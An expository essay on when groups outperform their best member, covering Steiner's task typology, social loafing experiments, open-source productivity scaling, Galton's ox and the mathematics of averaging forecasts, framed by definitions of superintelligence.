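# How human capability adds up across people, and when humanity combined is stronger than its best member

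## Group tasks and the comparison with the best member

Whether a group is stronger than its best member is one of the oldest questions in research on group performance, and the answer depends on the task. A thousand competent chess players who have to agree on each move can play no better than the best move any of them thinks of, and they play worse whenever they choose a different one. If a thousand people estimate the temperature of a room, the average of their guesses will usually be closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses, and sometimes closer than any of them. If a thousand mathematicians are looking for a proof, only one of them needs to find it. If the same mathematicians are checking cases by hand, they get through about a thousand times as many as one of them would.

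The comparison is relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because some definitions require a system to surpass the best individual human and others require it to surpass humanity as a whole. The two requirements are equivalent where a group does no better than its strongest member, but the second is much harder to meet where people's contributions add up.

### Steiner's classification

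The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from the social psychologist Ivan Steiner. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), he objected that researchers often failed to distinguish what groups get done from what they are capable of. In his 1972 book, *Group Process and Productivity*, he sorted tasks along three dimensions.

One difference between group tasks is whether people can split the work. Painting a house is divisible, since each painter can take a wall. Moving a piano is unitary, because everyone has to lift the same thing at the same time. Splitting the work helps most when it lets people specialise. *The Importance of the Social Situation* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) gives the example of a term paper where one student types well and another knows the library.

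Steiner also distinguished maximising tasks, where the group aims for quantity, from optimising tasks, where it aims for quality. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, illustrates both with a rafting trip. Getting down the river in record time is a maximising task, and choosing the ideal path through the rapids is an optimising one.

The combination rule, the way a task turns individual contributions into one group result, is the dimension that matters most when comparing a group with its best member. For example, five people working alone might score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, written as x₁ to xₙ with n = 5.

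| Combination rule | Group result | Everyday example | The five people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Tug of war | 26 |
| Compensatory | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | Averaging guesses at a room's temperature | 5.2 |
| Disjunctive | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Handing in one answer to a puzzle | 9 |
| Conjunctive | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Climbing a mountain on one rope | 2 |
| Discretionary | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with weights the group chooses | A quiz team deciding whose answer to trust | Anything from 2 to 9 |

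The weights in the last row are zero or more and sum to one. If the five people give half the weight to their strongest member and split the rest equally, they get about 6.6. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) lists only four Steiner types, leaving out the compensatory one.

On an additive task, the group outperforms its best member almost automatically, and among people of equal ability the total grows linearly with their number. On a disjunctive task, the group can at most match its best member. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022), a study of personality and team performance, uses a research team proving a theorem as its standard example. On a conjunctive task such as climbing as a group, extra people do harm because a larger party is more likely to include a very weak climber. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) points out that economists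 who study public goods have arrived at much the same distinctions. They call a sea wall a "weakest-link" good because it protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch, while a "best-shot" good depends on the single strongest effort.

Many tasks have no score, only success or failure. The maximum then corresponds to at least one person succeeding, and the minimum to everyone succeeding. If each of n people independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that all succeed is pⁿ. For example, if a thousand mathematicians each have a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it. But if a job has a thousand parts, each done by a different worker with a 99.9% chance of getting it right, the chance that every part is correct is only 37%. On disjunctive tasks, where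 one success is enough, each extra person helps less than the one before. When each person has a 50% chance, adding a third member to a pair raises the group's chance from 75% to 87.5%, while adding a twenty-first member to a group of twenty raises it by less than one in a million.

A task's type depends partly on how people organise themselves. The Hong Kong textbook calls climbing a mountain unitary. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck reply, in effect, that a sensible party divides the task. The better climbers go ahead over the hard passages, fix ropes and help the others up, so the party does better than its weakest member could alone. Task type is also a coarse label, and *The Task Space*, an experiment on 20 laboratory tasks, found that another well-known typology was poor at predicting when groups would win.

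### Averaging estimates and averaging ability

Compensatory tasks average members' judgements, so the 5.2 in the table should be assessed by its distance from the truth. A higher judgement is not necessarily a better one. Mistaking the five numbers for measures of ability would make 5.2 look mediocre, well below the best member's 9, and make averaging look like a waste of talent.

If the same five numbers are guesses at a quantity whose true value is 5.5, they are off by 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, or 1.9 on average. Their mean, 5.2, is off by only 0.3, which is closer than any of the five guesses, because the low and high guesses offset each other. If the true value is 10 instead, every guess is too low, so no errors cancel and the mean is off by 4.8, the same as the members' average error.

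Averaging therefore helps when guesses fall on both sides of the truth, which *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls bracketing. Participants in its experiments often believed that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than the average person. That is true only when both estimates fall on the same side of the truth.

### Potential, losses and gains

The results in the table are what the five people could achieve, and Steiner kept that apart from what they do achieve. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group size*, a dissertation on whose committee Steiner sat, laid out how the pieces fit. The task requires certain things, and the members bring certain knowledge and abilities. Together these fix the group's potential productivity, the most it could manage if it matched its people to the work perfectly. What the members then actually do is the process, and the process can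 only subtract:

Actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Suppose the five scores belong to five designs and the group can submit only one. Its potential is 9. If it submits the design worth 6 because a senior member drew it, the process loss is 3. In a tug of war, the same five have a potential of 26. If they pull out of time and manage only 20, their process loss is 6, twice as large, but they still pull more than double what their strongest member can. A group can therefore have a large process loss and still easily beat its best member, while on a disjunctive task even a group with no process loss only equals that member.

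Groups can fail to adopt a correct answer even on small problems. In one such problem, a man buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it again for $80, and the group has to work out his profit. The answer is $20, ten on each sale. The Hong Kong textbook reports an experiment in which only 80% of the groups where this answer came up adopted it.

Jorgensen applied the equation to students who answered eight multiple-choice questions alone and then in groups of up to seven. Scores rose with group size, as he had predicted, but process losses stayed roughly constant when he had expected them to grow too. He concluded that the model would have to account for group size and task in more detail before anyone could use it to forecast results. Part of the problem is that the equation defines process loss as whatever is left over, so it fits any outcome without explaining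 it.

It also has no room for a group that does better together than its members' separate abilities would suggest. Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau (1974), in *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness*, complained that research had dwelt on the barriers and neglected the groups that "click", where one member's remark sets off an idea in another and a third sees how to join the two. They admitted that such groups are so rare that they are hard to study. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck credit a later version of the equation to Hackman and Morris in 1975:

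Actual performance = group potential − process losses + process gains

The added term needs a different definition of potential, because a group can never exceed the most it could possibly achieve. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck define potential as what the same people would have produced independently, with their contributions combined in the best possible way. A group can then exceed its potential if being with others makes its members more capable or more eager than they were alone. Better coordination still cannot count as a gain, because the definition already assumes perfect coordination.

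### Nominal groups and two kinds of advantage

To measure what a group gains or loses by working together, we need an estimate of what its members would have done separately. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck imagine a study in which individuals pull 100 kilograms on average and groups of four pull 105. The groups pull slightly more than the average individual, but far less than the 400 kilograms we would expect from four people pulling separately. Early experimenters made roughly the mistake of comparing a whole group with one person when they found that groups solved more puzzles and arithmetic problems than individuals did, and solved them faster. By the mid-1950s, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing Team Performance*, several studies had shown that groups looked inefficient when researchers accounted for the number of people in them.

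The remedy is to compare the real group with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working separately, whose results the researcher pools. In a brainstorming experiment, for instance, each person writes a list in a separate room, and the researcher merges the lists and counts duplicate ideas once. The two groups differ only in whether their members interact, so the difference between their results measures how much interaction helped or hurt.

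*The Task Space* defines a real group as having a weak advantage if it beats a randomly chosen member of a nominal group, and a strong advantage if it beats the best member. If the five people above are the nominal group, an interacting group that scores 7 beats the random member's average of 5.2 but not the best member's score, so it has only a weak advantage. A weak advantage matters to an employer who would otherwise hire an average worker, but one who could hire the most capable person available needs a strong advantage to justify using a group.

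Some researchers compare each group's score with the scores its own members got alone. In the first experiment in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014), 146 Romanian students imagined they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked twelve items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in 48 small groups. The average group scored 0.2 points below the mean of its own members and 5.5 points below its best one. With this design, experimenters know exactly how able each group's members were, but everyone has already practised the task by the time the groups meet, so some of any improvement may come from practice rather than from working together.

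### Three meanings of "best member"

Whether a group has a strong advantage depends on who counts as its best member. One option is to choose whoever has the top score once the results are in. In a large crowd, that person's score is partly due to luck. If a thousand people each predict ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, and there is no reason to expect that person to get more than five right next time. Choosing the best member in hindsight therefore sets a high standard for the group to beat, based on someone nobody could have picked in advance.

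In a practical choice between a crowd and an expert, the crowd should be compared with the best member identified beforehand from a past record. Ratings make that person easy to identify in chess. Elsewhere people often go by reputation, and *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) reports that an average of everyone's estimates is often more accurate than the person the group considers most knowledgeable. A record of past performance is a better guide than reputation. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* used fantasy soccer, a game in which people pick professional players and score by how those players perform, and found that small crowds of good performers, selected in advance, beat the larger crowd. Many participants would also have done better by copying someone with a good record.

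The best member can also be defined separately for each problem, and may then be a different person every time. *Helping Groups Determine Their Most Accurate Member* (1996) found that the same individual was seldom the most accurate from one item to the next. Telling groups the true answers after each item helped them identify their most accurate member, but they matched that member's accuracy no more often. Because the best member changes, a crowd can be beaten by someone on each question and still finish ahead of everyone over a long series. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, the crowd's answer stood, on average, at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people beat it on a typical question. Yet the crowd was at least modestly better than average on every question, while even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

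Suppose two students take a ten-question test. One can answer questions 1 to 7 and the other questions 4 to 10, so each scores 7 alone, but together they know all ten answers. If they score 8 as a pair, they beat their best member but miss two questions that one of them could answer. This distinction was at issue in a dispute over a 1989 report by Michaelsen, Watson and Black, in which 215 of 222 student groups outscored their best member on course tests. Tindale, Larson and colleagues (1992) examined the claim in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*. Tindale and Larson looked at the individual questions and found that the groups never reached the score they would have had by adopting every correct answer that some member already held.

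## Tasks where contributions add up

When a group's result is the sum of its members' work, the group doesn't have to recognise the right answer when a member suggests it, as it would if it had to give a single answer. If one person can label 500 photographs in a day, a thousand people can label half a million, far more than the best labeller could alone. Checking the cases of a long proof, recording rainfall across a continent and searching a hillside for a lost walker all work the same way. Humanity exceeds its best member most clearly on tasks like these, because the best worker may be several times faster than the average one but hardly a million times faster.

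Only useful work counts towards the total, so people need a way to divide it. If a hillside is split into a thousand plots, a thousand searchers can cover all of them by each taking a different one. If each searcher picks a plot at random, they cover only about 632, because some plots get several searchers and others get none. Such poor coordination is one source of process loss on additive tasks. People may also try less hard in a group, and researchers took most of a century to separate this effect from poor coordination.

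### Pulling ropes and shouting

The oldest data come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who in the 1880s measured how well men pushed and pulled loads. He published the original article in 1913, but psychologists long knew his work only from a 1927 German summary. Kravitz and Martin (1986) described the original in *Ringelmann rediscovered* and found that comparing groups with individuals had been a secondary interest for him.

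In the best-known figures, one man pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three together with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg. The total rose as the group grew, but eight men pulled less than four times as hard as one. This fall in output per person as a group grows is called the Ringelmann effect. Ringelmann attributed it mainly to poor coordination, since people who pull at different moments or in different directions waste some of their strength.

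Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the experiment with 17 groups of six male students, using footrests to stop them slipping and an electronic gauge. Output per person fell to 82% of the solo level in groups of three, but only a little further, to 78%, in groups of six. This levelling-off matters for large groups, because if output per person kept falling by about seven percentage points per extra person, as in Ringelmann's figures, sixteen people would pull with no force at all.

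To isolate effort, Ingham and colleagues then had 36 students pull a rope in pretend groups. Each student wore a blindfold and believed that up to five others were pulling behind him. The others were confederates who grunted and swayed the rope an inch or two without adding any force. Because only one person was pulling, any drop had to come from motivation rather than poor coordination. The students pulled at 85% of their solo strength when they thought they were in a group of three and at 86% when they thought they were in a group of six.

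Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, suggested another explanation. Students who were not pulling had stood and watched, so someone pulling alone had the largest audience. People may have been showing off when alone rather than slacking in groups. In their own experiments, students made noise instead of pulling a rope. When groups of six male students clapped and shouted as loudly as they could, sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes.

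Those numbers are weak evidence of slacking. Unsynchronised sounds partly cancel, so the combined sound pressure of equally loud people grows only with the square root of their number. This effect alone would produce 71%, 50% and 41%, even if everyone shouted at full strength.

A second experiment avoided the problem by using pretend groups, and it also kept the size of the audience constant. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a shouting crowd, so they could not tell whether anyone else was shouting. On some trials a student shouted alone but believed others were shouting with him. The table gives output per person in the rope and shouting experiments as a percentage of the solo level.

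| Group size | Ringelmann's rope, real groups | Rope in 1974, real groups | Rope in 1974, pretended groups | Shouting in 1979, real groups | Shouting in 1979, pretended groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 66 | 82 |
| 3 | 85 | 82 | 85 | – | – |
| 6 | – | 78 | 86 | 36 | 74 |
| 8 | 49 | – | – | – | – |

Latané and colleagues called the drop in effort social loafing and concluded that it caused about half the loss in shouting, with poor coordination causing the rest. They thought loafing explained virtually all the loss in the 1974 rope experiments. It accounts for 15 of the 18 points lost in groups of three and 14 of the 22 lost in groups of six, so their explanation fits the smaller groups better.

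Latané and colleagues explain loafing partly by incentives. If an observer can measure only the total, each of n members gets about 1/n of the credit for any extra effort. If so, making individual contributions visible should reduce loafing. That is easy with photographs or proof cases but hard when people pull a rope together. Latané and colleagues also compared Soviet collective farms with Israeli kibbutzim. Private plots covered less than 1% of Soviet farmland but produced 21% of farm output by value, which suggested to them that peasants worked badly on the collective fields. On the kibbutzim, however, cows gave 21% more milk in 1963 than the rest of the country's herds. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the loss depends on how people run a group as well as on its size.

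### Mapping typhoon damage

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) gave people an hour of work that was much closer to a real job than pulling or shouting, which take a few seconds and little thought. They recruited 258 online workers into 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Every team received the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012, and had to pick out reports of damage, classify them and place them on a map. Pay depended on each worker's active time and on the team's result.

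Effort per person was about 30% lower in the largest teams than among people working alone. Members of large teams also shifted towards easier work. They spent about half as much time classifying events and more time discarding irrelevant tweets, which often took a single click.

Total performance still rose with team size, contrary to what one would expect from Brooks's law, the maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The largest teams did about as well in one hour as the volunteers who mapped the actual disaster had done in twelve, although many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate.

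Mao and colleagues also built nominal groups by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. They scored each group from 0 to 1, combining the share of real events it found with the share of its reports that were correct. Small nominal groups generally beat real teams, but the nominal groups' scores began to fall beyond about eight hours of combined work. Among groups of 16 or more, real teams averaged 0.535 and nominal groups 0.348. The nominal groups consistently found more of the real events, so discovery added up better when people worked apart. However, their merged lists were less accurate, probably because nobody removed duplicates and fixed mistakes.

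The evidence on large teams is thin, with only four teams of 16, four teams of 32, and 18 people working alone whose results could be pooled. The researchers' reference map also held only 49 events, and teams probably found the easy ones first, so some of the diminishing returns may have come from teams running out of events to find.

### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects, in which anyone can propose changes to a shared program, offer a much larger record of people working together. Two research teams at ETH Zurich studied that record and reached opposite conclusions.

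Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the commits, or submitted changes, along with the developers who were active in the same window. Output R grew faster than the number of active developers c:

R ∝ c^β, with β about 4/3 on average

Doubling the number of active developers therefore came with about 2.5 times as many commits. However, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. They counted anyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured weekly output by how much text the commits changed. By that measure, total output grew only as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team added about 10%.

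Much of the gap comes from who counts as a member. A project might have 100 contributors over ten months, with 10 active in a quiet week and 30 in the rush before a release. If members are counted over five days, the team triples just as output jumps, even if the deadline caused both. Counted over 295 days, the team has 100 members in both weeks, including anyone who fixed two bugs in spring and then left. Scholtes and colleagues found that output per team member fell with team size to the power −0.86. Output per developer active that week fell much more gently, with an exponent of −0.36, but it still fell, so the choice of denominator does not explain the whole gap.

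An exponent above one, even if real, does not necessarily mean that people make each other more productive. Sornette and colleagues proposed that one commit may trigger others, for example when somebody notices a bug and fixes it. They also proposed an explanation that requires no interaction between developers. Suppose the chance that a developer makes more than r commits falls off as 1/r^μ. Among c developers, the largest contribution is roughly the size that one developer in c exceeds, which is c^(1/μ). If μ is below 1, the largest contributor accounts for a substantial share of the total however many people join, so the total also grows as c^(1/μ). A μ of 3/4 gives the exponent of 4/3.

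Under this explanation, larger groups do better because they are more likely to include someone exceptionally productive. That weakens the case for the crowd, because when μ is 3/4, the group's total output averages only about four times that of its top contributor. The pattern must eventually stop, since one person can write only so much code. The explanation also fits some projects poorly. For the Apache web server, it predicts an exponent of about 1.1 from the measured μ of 0.92, but the observed exponent was 1.5.

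Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied to their critics in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* that the two teams had studied projects of different sizes. Most of the projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 developers, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette concluded that their result held for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite might hold for larger projects.

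In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this by applying both methods to both sets of projects. The table shows how many projects had output growing faster than headcount.

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study | Projects from the 2016 study |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| 2016 method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method clearly matters more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to a statistical filter in the 2014 method, which kept only periods with a slope significantly different from zero and so excluded those with shallow slopes. Without the filter, the number of projects with output growing more slowly than headcount rose from 4 to 30. The 2016 method had a bias in the other direction. Developers often write code privately and upload it in bulk when a project starts, which makes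 a tiny team appear to produce an enormous amount. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of projects with output growing faster than headcount from 29 to 76.

Even after these corrections, the methods differed by almost 49 percentage points in the share of projects where output grew faster than headcount. Most plausibly, small teams sometimes gain from extra members, while large ones lose output per head. A later study by Gote and colleagues, summarised by Gut and Goldman, found slight gains of scale below 20 contributors and losses above that.

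### What a million people can produce

A simple curve describes the case in which each extra person adds something, but less than the one before:

Output of N people = output of one person × N^α, with α below 1

Fitting the curve to Ringelmann's results for individuals and groups of eight gives α = 0.66. Latané and colleagues fitted a similar curve to their pretended groups and found that effort per person fell as N^(−0.14), so total effort grew as N^0.86 (α = 0.86). The table extrapolates from several values of α to a million people.

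| α | Basis | A million people compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.86 | Effort in pretended shouting groups | About 145,000 times |
| 0.7 | Round figure for illustration | About 16,000 times |
| 0.66 | Ringelmann's groups of eight | About 9,000 times |
| 0.14 | Text changed by open-source teams, counting inactive members | About 7 times |

Nobody has measured a million people pulling a rope, so extending a curve this far from groups of six or eight is only an illustration. The levelling-off in the 1974 experiment suggests a more favourable estimate. If everyone in a huge group kept producing 78% of their solo output, a million people would produce 780,000 times as much as one. The bottom row is less favourable, but it describes people changing the same program and includes members who did nothing that week. For work that splits cleanly, such as labelling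 photographs, 0.7 is probably pessimistic.

Even with an exponent of 0.7, a fairly small group can outproduce an outstanding individual. About 27 average workers produce more than someone ten times as productive as any one of them, and about 720 produce more than someone a hundred times as productive. A million average workers would produce in a day what one of them would produce in about 43 years of working every day.

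The worker could still do it in those 43 years, because one person can do each piece. Adding people multiplies the number of pieces finished without making any piece harder. A million people who can each check one case can complete a proof with a million cases, but their combined work will not produce a proof that depends on an idea none of them has.

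## Averaging estimates and forecasts

A crowd's average estimate can become more accurate as the crowd grows, because one person's mistake may offset another's. The average itself does not grow with the size of the crowd, as a total does. The best-known example comes from Francis Galton, a British statistician who analysed a competition to guess the weight of an ox.

### Galton's ox

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1%.

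Both figures were slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) found a median of 1,208 lb and a weight of 1,197 lb in the worksheets. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft, so his figures no longer matched the 11 lb error he had calculated. He seems to have noticed the mismatch and changed the wrong number.

The mean of the guesses was 1,197 lb, which was exactly right. Galton published it only after a reader asked, because he preferred the median. According to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton, he complained that averaging gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

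It took some luck for the mean to match the true weight exactly. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so even if they were independent and had no shared bias, the mean of 787 of them would typically miss by about 2 lb. One competitor also guessed exactly 1,197 lb, so the crowd's mean only tied with its best member, and its median was less accurate.

The crowd may also have been unusually knowledgeable. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that Galton's guesses came from experts, since butchers and farmers judge cattle for a living. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this.

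### Why the mean beats the average guesser

Let G be the true value, gᵢ each person's guess and m the mean of all the guesses. Each person's error has two parts, their distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

gᵢ − G = (gᵢ − m) + (m − G)

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, 2(gᵢ − m)(m − G). It vanishes when we average over everyone, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives an identity often called the diversity prediction theorem:

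(m − G)² = average of (gᵢ − G)² − average of (gᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the crowd's mean guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of those guesses. For example, suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 70, 90, 105, 120 and 130, so their mean is 103.

| Guess | Squared distance from the truth | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
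| 70 | 900 | 1,089 |
| 90 | 100 | 169 |
| 105 | 25 | 4 |
| 120 | 400 | 289 |
| 130 | 900 | 729 |
| Average | 465 | 456 |

The difference is 9, the square of the mean's error of 3. The mean is more accurate than any of the five people here, since even the closest guess is off by 5.

The spread can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's. But the crowd can still do worse than most of its members. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) describes a survey in which 85% of 39 economists forecast US economic output more accurately than their mean did. Four forecasts were so far off that they made the mean inaccurate, but they also raised the average error, so the identity still held. Such outliers affect the median less, and the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the crowd.

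By this identity, more spread makes the mean more accurate only if the average squared error grows by less than the spread does. Anything that changes the spread usually changes the individual errors too, so seeking as much disagreement as possible can make the mean less accurate. If the person who guessed 130 had guessed 160, the spread would rise from 456 to 924, but the average squared error would rise by more, from 465 to 1,005. The mean would move to 109, three times as far from the truth as before.

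Reia and Fontanari also found this in real forecasts. Economists' mean forecast of output tended to be worse when they disagreed more, probably because people disagree most about whatever is hardest to predict. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead.

### What a larger crowd cannot remove

The identity describes guesses whose true answer we already know. Predicting how much a larger crowd will help requires some assumptions about its errors. Suppose each of N judges has a bias b, the same for everyone, and an error that varies around it with standard deviation s. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the mean is then the sum of N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρs², all divided by N². Adding the squared bias gives

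Expected squared error of the mean = b² + ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/N

Only the last term shrinks as the crowd grows. Butchers who trained on a leaner breed might guess too low for every ox they see, which is a bias. A thick coat might make one ox look too heavy to everybody. This is a correlated error rather than a bias, because the next ox may look too light. Nobody can tell the two apart in a single contest, and adding guessers doesn't reduce either one.

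If judges share a bias of 3, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, one judge typically misses by about 20. The average of ten judges' estimates misses by 11 and the average of a million by 9.4, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first few people. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, gives a classroom example in which students guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. One student's guess is off by $45 on average, the mean of two by $35 and the mean of three by $30.

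We can express the cost of correlation as an effective number, the number of fully independent judges who would be as informative as the actual crowd. Leaving bias aside, k independent judges have an expected squared error of s²/k. Setting this equal to the correlated crowd's error and solving for k gives

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Size of crowd | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
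|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

As the number of judges N grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. When ρ is 0.2, even the average of everyone alive is no more accurate than the average of five independent judges. The same limit applies to votes. Researchers have also measured such correlations in AI models.

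Some of the correlation comes from people copying one another. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, some participants saw the running median before they answered numerical questions. The crowd's answer fell from the 66th percentile of individual answers to the 63rd, although its average percentage error was no worse. When the first few answers were poor, the crowd's answer never recovered.

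Averaging works even better when errors tend to go in opposite directions than when they are independent. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues show in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible. By the formula above, the average of two judges whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as the average of four independent judges. Large crowds can make only limited use of this, because the errors of 101 people cannot all have a correlation below −0.01 with one another.

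A less accurate judge can therefore improve an average more than a more accurate one. Suppose an analyst and two colleagues are all unbiased, and the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 10, giving an expected squared error of 100. Averaging with the first colleague, who is equally accurate but whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the analyst's, reduces this to 95. Averaging instead with the second, whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 but are independent of the analyst's, reduces it to about 81.

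Professional forecasters seem to share a large part of their errors. Reia and Fontanari compared 8,650 rounds of economic forecasts with simulated ones that had the same spread but were independent and centred on the truth. The average of the simulated forecasts was more accurate than every individual forecast in 16.3% of rounds, and more accurate than most of them in 99.8%. For the real forecasts, the figures were 1.7% and 66.8%. Reia and Fontanari attribute the gap to bias, but an event that no forecaster expected, such as a sudden recession, would have the same effect.

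### Choosing a judge in advance

Someone who has to act on a forecast can follow the crowd or trust one person, and Davis-Stober and colleagues define a wise crowd by comparing these two options. A crowd is wise if the expected squared error of a weighted average of its judgements is no larger than that of a member picked at random, where the odds may favour more skilled members. The more the odds favour them, the harder it is for a crowd to meet the definition.

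Davis-Stober and colleagues proved that people's estimates can always be weighted so that the crowd's combined estimate is, on average, at least as accurate as that of one person picked from the crowd. Weighting each person by their chance of being picked achieves this. If one person is certain to be picked, that person gets all the weight and the crowd only ties. An equally weighted average has no such guarantee, but they found that it is usually more accurate too, unless the best judge can be identified with certainty.

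If two judges are unbiased and independent, their average is more accurate than the better judge alone unless the other's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. Relying on one judge instead of the average therefore makes sense only when that judge is known to be much more accurate than the rest.

Such judges are hard to find in economics. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months he ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early version of Mannes, Soll and Larrick's *The wisdom of select crowds*, uses his case to introduce a compromise, ranking judges by past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the top few.

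They tested it on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six economic indicators. The table shows each method's error as a percentage of the average judge's error. The small-crowd figures are averages over crowds of the top two judges, the top three, and so on up to the top ten.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
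|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 63 | 79 |
| Best judge, by latest result | 88 | 85 |
| Best judge, by longer record | 75 | 90 |
| Small crowd, by latest result | 66 | 74 |
| Small crowd, by longer record | 58 | 76 |

In both kinds of data, a single judge chosen for past accuracy did worse than the average of everyone. The small crowds did at least about as well as that average, and economists chosen by their latest result did clearly better. Choosing several people is less risky than choosing one because you only need to find some of the better judges, and their errors can still offset each other. The published version recommends choosing about five people.

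People often choose one expert's forecast when the average would serve them better. Mannes and colleagues had students bet on economists' forecasts of an interest rate over 24 rounds. Half the students could choose only between a single economist and the average of all eleven, and they chose a single economist 80% of the time. Always choosing the average would have beaten all but three of the economists, and only 16 of the 80 students in the whole experiment did better than that.

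A long record of a person's past estimates is more useful where skill persists. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, some participants were consistently better than the crowd at estimating countries' populations. Hardly anyone was consistently good at estimating retail prices, and there the crowd did better than nearly everyone once the researchers scored all 20 questions together. With this scoring, the crowd ranked at about the 86th percentile on average across the 50 topics.

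### Choosing a winner in hindsight

Crowds look much weaker when compared with whichever member turns out to have been closest. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) analysed 15,455 contests from a long-running survey of professional forecasters. In each contest, a panel of 35 economists on average predicted one indicator for one quarter.

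| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Closest economist in each contest | 15% |
| Crowd, by mean or median | About 20% |
| Economist picked at random | 22% |
| Standard statistical model | 31% |

The mean forecast beat every economist in 1.5% of contests, and the median forecast in 2.6%. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that the crowd's reputation comes mostly from people remembering its successes.

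The 15%, however, combines the closest forecasts from all the contests rather than showing any one economist's record, and nobody could have picked those forecasts in advance.

Picking winners this way would make them look good even if everyone had the same skill. Imagine 35 equally able economists whose errors are independent, unbiased and follow a bell curve. The closest economist's error would be about 4% of the average economist's, and the error of the mean of all 35 would be about 17%, so the winner would usually beat the mean.

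In the real contests, the winner's error was about two-thirds of a random entrant's, far above 4%. The whole panel must often have erred in the same direction, leaving nobody close to the truth. These shared errors explain both why the winners were not very accurate and why the crowd was only slightly more accurate than a random member.

The gap between 20% and 22% probably understates how much averaging helps. The crowd was within 5% of the truth in 58% of contests, so much of its average error must come from a minority of very large misses. Mannes and colleagues used the same survey, though fewer indicators, and found that averaging reduced error by 21%. They scaled the errors in each round by that round's average so that a few very large errors wouldn't dominate the result.

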